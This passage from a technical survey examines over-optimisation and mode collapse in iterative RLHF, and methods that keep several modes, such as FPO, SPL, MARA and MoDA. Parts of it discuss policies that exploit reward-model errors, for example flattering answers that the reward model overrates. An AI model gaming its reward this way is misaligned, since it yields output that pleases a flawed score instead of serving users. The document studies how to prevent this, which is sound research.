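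The best results came from fitting each reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. By the fourth round, only a quarter of those came from the latest policy, and another quarter came from the initial model. Most of the benefit seems to come from having more comparisons rather than from mixing old and new responses. The pooled dataset was four times as large as one round's data, and when Wolf and colleagues drew a mixture the size of a single round, training on it did only slightly better than training on the latest round alone. Averaging or combining the reward models from different rounds did not beat pooling the data, although it came close with the larger reward models.

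The most reliable starting point for each round was the initial model. When each round continued from the last policy and measured the KL penalty from there (α = 1), the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of entropy from the prolonged training. Starting partway between the last round's starting and final weights gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover.

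This is the closest experimental parallel to the danger of a fully refreshed reference, but it measures response quality, not how many modes survive. The gold model also gives every response a single score, so the simulated raters never disagree or prefer responses in a cycle. Restarting also means that the policy has to relearn in every round what it had already learned.

### Alignment collapse

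A new round of comparisons corrects the reward model only if the model can represent the correction. The linear reward model in the earlier length example cannot. After a first round of comparisons between short responses, the policy writes responses that are too long. Comparisons between those long responses reverse the reward model's slope, and the policy shifts back toward short ones. Pooling both rounds doesn't help, because the two slopes cancel.

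In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) use the term "alignment collapse" for a loop in which the policy exploits a reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting responses reinforces those errors. "Collapse" here means a loss of quality, with or without a loss of variety.

They trace the problem to a missing term in the policy's gradient. Write θ for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's. The policy's objective J depends on both, and φ in turn depends on θ, because the next reward model trains on the policy's responses. By the chain rule, the full gradient is

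∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ/dθ).

Standard methods use only ∂J/∂θ, as if the reward model would never change. The second part, which Gauthier and colleagues call the steering term, measures how producing a response now changes the retrained reward model's scores. They show that including it is the same as adding a correction to each response's reward. The derivation assumes that the reward model's training has a single best solution, which is not true of large neural networks.

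The exact correction requires inverting a matrix with one row for every parameter of the reward model, so Gauthier and colleagues simplify it. If the reward model trains on direct scores, the simplified reward is

r(y) − γ · (r(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇r(y)‖²,

where U is the response's true value, γ sets the strength of the correction, and ‖∇r(y)‖² measures how far one training step on y would move y's own score. The policy pays a charge for responses that the reward model overrates and earns a bonus for those it underrates. If γ · ‖∇r(y)‖² is 0.5, the flattering answer's reward falls from 2 to 0, while the good answer, which the reward model scores correctly, stays at 1. The policy then prefers the good answer before any retraining takes place.

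The simplification also changes the incentive. The exact term rewards a response for raising the retrained model's scores for the policy's responses in general, even if the higher scores are no more accurate. The simplified term depends instead on the error in the response's own score.

Since U is unknown in practice, the researchers propose a version that compares the two most recent reward models. If the latest one scores a response lower than its predecessor did, the response was probably overrated, and the method penalises the policy for it. They call the general approach foresighted policy optimisation (FPO) and also derive versions for pairwise comparisons.

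To test it, they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 iterations. In each iteration, the policy generated eight candidate responses, another copy of the Llama model scored them, and the policy was trained on the highest-scoring one, with or without a correction. A separate language model then compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
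|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with the rater's true preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63% |
| FPO with estimates from successive reward models, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 55% |

The 63% figure overstates what a developer could expect, because that version uses the rater's own preferences to choose among candidates, which standard training can't do. The version with estimates is the fairer test, and it wins only 52.5% of the time if each tie counts as half a win. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06.

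The researchers also trained only the last layer of the reward model. In their small-network experiments, alignment collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true values, and a more capable one could greatly improve standard training. The Llama set-up may therefore favour the correction. Wolf and colleagues trained their reward models in full and found that ordinary repeated rounds reduced over-optimisation, so FPO has not yet been shown to help when the reward model has enough capacity.

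### Training on the responses people choose

A policy can also narrow over repeated rounds without any reward model. Suppose people see two of a model's responses, choose one, and the next model learns to imitate the chosen responses. If the model gives the preferred response with probability p and people choose it over its rival 60% of the time, the next model gives it with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p) · 0.6.

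Starting from 50%, this gives 55%, 60% and 65% in the next three generations and passes 99% after 22. The odds grow by 20–25% per generation, so the process resembles α = 1 with smaller steps.

Several papers study such loops, mostly for image generators. The title of *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) states their basic result. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Under repeated curation, the model produced more and more aeroplanes, the class the simulated users liked most. Adding real pictures to the training data brought the output back towards the real mix of classes, but a small share of real pictures did not protect the model against users who chose maliciously.

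People's tastes may also change with what they see. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove that when users gradually come to prefer what the model shows them, training only on chosen outputs leads to a single dominant output. Which output dominates depends on which had the advantage at the start, so the final model may be poor evidence of what people originally wanted. With a large enough share of fixed reference data, the system reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point.

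In the 60–40 example with fixed tastes, if a fifth of each generation's training data comes from a source that contains both responses equally, the preferred response settles at 68% instead of approaching 100%. With a twentieth, it settles at 89%. Mixing in this data is more like lowering α than lowering λ, because the model imitates the added data directly. Adding old responses to a set of comparisons only changes what the other responses are compared with, so the policy can still stop producing the old ones.

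### When another round helps

Chen and colleagues list several studies in which preference training on the latest policy's responses did better than training on a fixed dataset. This fits the benefits of coverage described earlier. It also doesn't conflict with the collapse results, because a round can both give the reward model new information and apply old preferences again.

A second round of RLHF can concentrate the policy further even when it adds no information about what people like. In the earlier 60–40 example, one round at τ = 0.1 gives the favourite a probability of 98.3%. A second round with the same reference policy gives the same result, however many new judgements the developer collects. If the developer instead makes the trained policy the new reference, the favourite's probability rises to 99.97%.

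New rounds are therefore most useful early, when the policy produces responses that raters have seldom judged but that still vary enough to compare. The reward model must be able to represent what the new judgements show, and keeping the old comparisons helps. Once the reward model stops improving, further rounds with a moving reference mostly narrow the policy.

Researchers have yet to vary α and λ separately in a language model trained on human judgements while counting the modes that survive. A developer can still test whether a round's new comparisons reduce the policy's variety by running the round twice from the same starting policy and with the same reference policy, once with the new comparisons and once with only the old ones. If the policy loses as much variety in both runs, the new comparisons did not cause the loss, and the developer can then check the reference policy and the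 KL weight.

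## Objectives and methods that keep several modes

The simplest way to avoid a narrow policy is to stop training early. When 60% of raters prefer one of two responses, unpenalised training from a reference policy that gives each response equal probability reaches a 60–40 split at t = 1. Stopping there doesn't change the optimum, so the policy would still collapse if training continued. Other methods change the optimum, add a reward for responses that differ from others, or keep the policy fixed and change the prompt.

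### Separate weights for variety and the reference policy

A KL weight of 1 also gives 60–40 when the reference policy is even, but it ties the policy closely to an uneven one. Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method of Slocum and colleagues, gives the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights. With τ_H for the weight on entropy and τ_ref for the pull towards the reference policy, the policy maximises

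Σ π(y) · r(y) + τ_H · H(π) + τ_ref · Σ π(y) · log π_ref(y),

and the optimum is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(τ_ref/τ_H) · exp(r(y)/τ_H).

With τ_H = 1, SPL returns 60–40 for any τ_ref if the reference policy gives both responses equal probability. If the reference policy instead gives the favourite only 10%, setting τ_ref = 0.1 reduces the 9 to 1 odds against it to about 1.25 to 1. Combined with the 60–40 preference, these odds give the favourite 55% at the optimum, compared with 14% under an ordinary KL weight of 1.

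An entropy term doesn't help if its weight is small. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that entropy regularisation, like a KL penalty, turns small reward gaps into large probability ratios. At τ_H = 0.1, the favourite's probability is back at 98.3%.

Separate weights also limit the concentration that comes from replacing the reference policy after every round. Each round multiplies the earlier log-odds by τ_ref/τ_H before adding the new preference. At τ_H = 1 and τ_ref = 0.1, the favourite's probability therefore settles at 61% instead of approaching 100%.

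The SPL optimum is the DPO optimum with the probability of each whole response raised to the power τ_ref/τ_H and then rescaled. Sampling temperature does the same one token at a time. The two are equivalent for one-word answers, so sampling the 98.3% policy at temperature 10 would give a 60–40 split. In longer texts, small chances of a bad token add up, and Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell quickly at temperatures above 1.

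They trained Mistral 7B Instruct on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset with τ_ref at 0.1 and τ_H between 0.1 and 1.1. They paired each of three quality measures, including win rate on a chatbot benchmark, with each of three diversity measures, including embedding distance. In all nine pairings, SPL gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with a raised temperature. In six of the nine, it also did better than every sampling method they tried.

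In a second experiment, they trained another Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback preferences and tested it on mathematics problems with checkable answers. On hard school problems with 128 attempts each, SPL outperformed DPO by 10% and DPO at a raised temperature by 4%. SPL needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. The best results came from values of τ_H between the ordinary setting and 1, not from the setting that returns 60–40.

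### Matching the raters' proportions

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, choose the proportions they want the policy to produce, then derive the penalty that gives them. In their example, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether customers split 90–10 or 20–80. A preference-matching policy gives each response y with probability proportional to exp(r(y)), so when people split 60–40 between two responses, it produces them in that ratio.

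Suppose the objective adds some function R of a response's own probability to its reward. At the optimum, r(y) + R(π) + π · R′(π) must be the same for every response. The last two terms are the derivative of π · R(π), and preference matching requires r(y) to equal log π(y) plus a constant. The derivative of π · R(π) must therefore be −log π plus a constant, and integrating gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

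The terms with C₁ and C₂ contribute the same total for every policy, which leaves an entropy bonus with a weight of 1 and no reference policy. This is SPL with τ_H = 1 and τ_ref = 0.

The objective fails on real text. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with it, the model's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. The gap was smaller for Llama 2 7B, whose perplexity was 7.15 with the objective and 5.48 with ordinary RLHF.

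A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ sequences of 100 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. If 10⁴³ of them are sensible, the reward for nonsense must be about 940 points lower for nonsense to be no more common in total than sensible text. The reference policy normally keeps nonsense rare, but SPL weakens that protection when τ_ref is much smaller than τ_H. SPL's trained models probably still produced readable text because its DPO-style loss compares only responses from the dataset and never pushes the policy towards nonsense.

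Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only where the reference policy's probability exceeds a threshold, and use an ordinary KL penalty with a weight of 1 elsewhere. The optimal policy is proportional to exp(r(y)) above the threshold and to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)) below it, so it gives a 60–40 split if both responses are above the threshold. Their thresholds of 0.1 to 0.5 make sense only for single tokens, since a long response almost never has such a high probability. The theorem concerns whole responses, so it doesn't directly cover the trained models.

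They trained both models with PPO on the Helpful and Harmless data and measured how far each policy's relative probabilities for two responses diverged from the reward model's preference between them. In the main comparison, this divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

The same results contain no evidence that more modes survived, and the researchers did not count distinct ideas. Entropy, apparently measured per token, was lower than under ordinary RLHF in all nine Llama settings. In the setting with a divergence of 1.57, it was 0.79, compared with 1.05. The responses were also longer, at 254 tokens compared with 108, so the entropy of a whole response may have risen only because there was more text.

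Preference matching is also affected by the way μ changes the reward. In the A/B/C example, the rewards fitted under an even μ give A 39%, B 49% and C 13%, and the μ that rarely includes C swaps A and B. This change is smaller than the one at τ = 0.1, from 90% B to 91% A, but neither result matches the shares of raters who ranked each answer first, which were 60% for A, 35% for B and 5% for C.

### Equal probability for every good response

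GX-Chen and colleagues aim for equal shares instead of proportional ones. In their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), the developer sets a reward threshold for a good response. Among the responses that reach it, the one most likely under the reference policy becomes the anchor, z. Every good response then receives the reward

r(z) + τ · log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)),

and the others keep their own. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum cancels π_ref(y), so every good response ends with the same probability. The 60–40 preference becomes 50–50 at any τ if both responses pass. If only the favourite passes, its reward doesn't change and the ordinary optimum of 98.3% at τ = 0.1 remains.

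When a rare correct answer and a common one earn equal rewards, MARA can make the rare one as likely as the common one, which no choice of τ can do. In a test with checkable answers, Qwen2.5 3B had to pick 1 or 2 at random and earned a reward of 1 for either answer. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually the one the starting model preferred. Many of the MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often.

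In the test closer to RLHF, GX-Chen and colleagues used a learned reward model to train Qwen3 1.7B on real chatbot requests. They added MARA to the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO and set the threshold at a high percentile of each batch's rewards. These results are from the preprint, on a separate set of prompts.

| | Score from a second reward model | Distinct answers | Embedding diversity |
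|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard error for distinct answers is about 0.25, so the forward version's gain over RLOO is about two standard errors and the reverse version's is less than one. Embedding diversity did not recover with either version. Both versions scored slightly below RLOO on the reward model used for training (15.42 and 15.33 against 15.56), so their higher scores on the second reward model might reflect less over-optimisation.

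### Fitting the policy to a target distribution

Inverse probability scaling, the remedy in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, divides each reward by the current probability of its outcome. The average scaled reward is then Σ π(y) · r(y)/π(y), or Σ r(y), which is the same for every policy. The method works only because training treats the probability in the denominator as a constant. The score of response y then changes at the rate

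r(y) − π(y) · Σ r(y′), summed over all responses y′,

which is zero when π(y) is proportional to r(y). Supervised training on examples that appear in proportion to their rewards would produce the same average update.

Whether this returns 60–40 depends on the scale of the rewards, which must not be negative. Bradley–Terry strengths, exp(r(y)), give the right split because their ratio is 60 to 40. If the Bradley–Terry scores, r(y), are used instead, adding a constant to them changes the split. Scores of 0.405 and 0 give 100–0, 1.405 and 1 give 58–42, and 10.405 and 10 give 51–49.

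The coverage gains described earlier for Gemma 3 4B came from puzzles with checkable answers, not human preferences. The gains depended on group size, because the method estimates each answer's probability from its frequency in a group of samples. On the puzzle about causal graphs, the model found 17.6% of the valid answers with groups of 4, barely more than the 16% it found with ordinary GRPO. With groups of 16 it found 43.9% at the best setting, but with groups of 32 it found only 25.6% at that setting.

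Distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), from *Beyond Mode Collapse*, adds a penalty to the ordinary GRPO loss. The penalty is the mean squared difference between the policy's shares and target shares across each group of sampled responses. The target share of a response y is proportional to exp(r(y)/a), where r(y) is its reward and a is a temperature. DMPO computes the policy's shares from each response's average log-probability per token.

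At a = 1 and for one-token responses, the penalty alone is smallest at 60–40. The GRPO part still pushes towards the favourite, so the policy reaches 60–40 only if the penalty far outweighs it. The paper concludes that in this limit the policy becomes proportional to exp(r(y)/a), but this fails for longer responses because their log-probabilities are averaged over tokens. If two responses have 100 tokens each, a gap of 0.405 in average log-probability is a total gap of 40.5, or odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1.

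The DMPO experiments also used checkable rewards. On hard optimisation problems such as route planning, DMPO's solution quality was 43.9%, against 40.1% for GRPO, and on versions with images it was 43.1% against 38.4%. Higher solution quality supports the claim that DMPO explores better, but it doesn't show how many kinds of solution the policy kept.

The table compares these targets in the 60–40 example, including a case where the reference policy gives the favourite only 10% of the time.

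| Method and setting | Favourite's share, even reference | Favourite's share, 10% under the reference |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, τ = 0.1 | 98.3% | 87% |
| KL penalty, τ = 1 | 60% | 14% |
| SPL, τ_H = 1 and τ_ref = 0.1 | 60% | 55% |
| Preference matching | 60% | 60% |
| MARA, both responses above the threshold | 50% | 50% |
| Inverse probability scaling, strengths as rewards, no KL penalty | 60% | 60% |
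| DMPO penalty alone, a = 1, one-token responses | 60% | 60% |

### Rewarding difference between responses

A diversity reward scores a response partly by how much it differs from other responses to the same prompt. *Forty Shades of Blue* describes several versions. DARLING multiplies a quality score by a diversity score, while DivPO runs DPO on responses chosen to be both good and unusual. The paper's own method, MoDA, trains one model to play six roles. The system prompt contains only a label such as "You are role 3", and training determines how the roles differ.

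For each prompt, every role writes a response and a reward model scores it. The response gets a diversity reward only if its score passes a threshold calculated from five responses by the original model. That reward is (1 − s)/2, where s is the cosine similarity between the response's embedding and that of the nearest response from another role. Using the nearest response prevents one outlier from raising the whole group's rewards. Separate penalties discourage excessive length, switching language and mentioning the role.

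The diversity reward changes the optimum as well as how training approaches it, because roles that converge on one response lose reward however long training continues. MoDA has no formula for this optimum that would give a 60–40 split. If there are two roles and two acceptable responses, and the diversity reward outweighs the difference in quality, the optimum assigns a different response to each role. Choosing a role at random then produces a 50–50 split, whatever share of raters prefers each response.

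The researchers trained Qwen3 8B with MoDA and compared it with DivPO on open-ended tasks. Embedding diversity was 0.482 for MoDA and 0.274 for the strongest DivPO version, and the effective number of different responses was 4.4 against 2.86. MoDA's average accuracy on seven general benchmarks was 10.3 percentage points higher than the original model's and 7.0 higher than DivPO's. This gain is surprisingly large for a method aimed at diversity, and the quality part of the reward may explain some of it.

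Training directly rewarded distance between embeddings, which partly explains a higher score on embedding diversity. Counting distinct answers is a more independent check. In 100 responses to "Name a shade of blue", MoDA produced 40 different shades and the original model about 18. This result comes from one prompt, with the roles switched on, and nobody measured which shades people would name.

### Asking for several answers at once

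Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed along with their account of typicality bias, requires no training. The user asks for several metaphors about time, each with a probability, instead of just one. A policy that answers "a river" almost every time may still be able to produce others, and a list that repeats the river five times would be a poor answer to the new request. The model also conditions each item on the earlier ones, which it can't do when samples are drawn independently.

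The policy's distribution over lists can be just as concentrated as its distribution over single answers, but one list contains several modes. In the 60–40 example, if the model listed both answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, a program that sampled from the list using those probabilities would return a 60–40 split. However, ordinary preference training doesn't check such probabilities against what people prefer. If the program instead sampled evenly from the two answers, the split would be 50–50.

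In the earlier experiment on replies with different values, asking for four varied replies at once recovered traditional replies that independent samples rarely included. The prompt asked for diverse values, not probabilities, so this is evidence for asking for several replies at once, but not for verbalized sampling itself.

Prompting doesn't always help. *Forty Shades of Blue* also tested String Seed of Thought, a prompting method that has the model use a random string as a source of variety. It produced about 16 shades of blue in 100 responses, slightly fewer than the original model produced without it.

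### Costs and choices

A more varied policy usually has a lower average reward. That may be acceptable when the alternatives are good, but keeping more modes can also give bad responses a large share of the output. Suppose 100 mediocre responses each lose to the best one 95% of the time. Preference matching gives each mediocre response 1/19 of the best one's probability, so together they make up 84% of the output. With inverse probability scaling, 100 responses with a reward of 0.1 make up 91% of the output, leaving 9% for a single response with a reward of 1. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* itself states that greater diversity can preserve low-quality modes if the reward does not penalise them enough.

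A quality threshold removes these responses only if the reward model scores them correctly. In the earlier example where the reward model overrates a flattering answer, MARA with a threshold of 1 would give that answer the same share as the good one. That is better than what long unpenalised training produces, but far worse than the reference policy, which hardly ever produces the flattering answer.

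Most of these methods also need a rule for deciding when two responses count as the same. Without one, ideas with many possible wordings crowd out ideas with few. If the preferred response in the 60–40 example has a second wording that people like equally well, the two wordings together get 75% of the output under preference matching and 67% under MARA. Clone-robust weighting addresses a similar problem in fitting the reward, but it also needs a measure of distance between responses.

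Inverse probability scaling avoids the problem in puzzles, where a program can tell whether two answers are the same. If 16 metaphors are all worded differently and the method counts exact texts, each has a frequency of 1/16 and the scaling has no effect. Embeddings can group the metaphors, but embeddings also reflect style, so a model could earn a diversity reward by rewriting the same river metaphor in a different tone.

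The developer therefore chooses which differences matter, how good a mode must be to be kept, and whether modes should have equal or proportional shares. Proportional shares reflect the preferences of the people who supplied the comparisons, who may not resemble the users. Xiao and colleagues want preference matching only on prompts with no single correct answer, so someone has to identify those prompts.

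MoDA lets users make part of this decision when they run the model. A user who wants one answer to a factual question can omit the role label and get the model's ordinary response. A user who wants ideas can run all six roles and choose among the results, though training has already determined how the roles differ.
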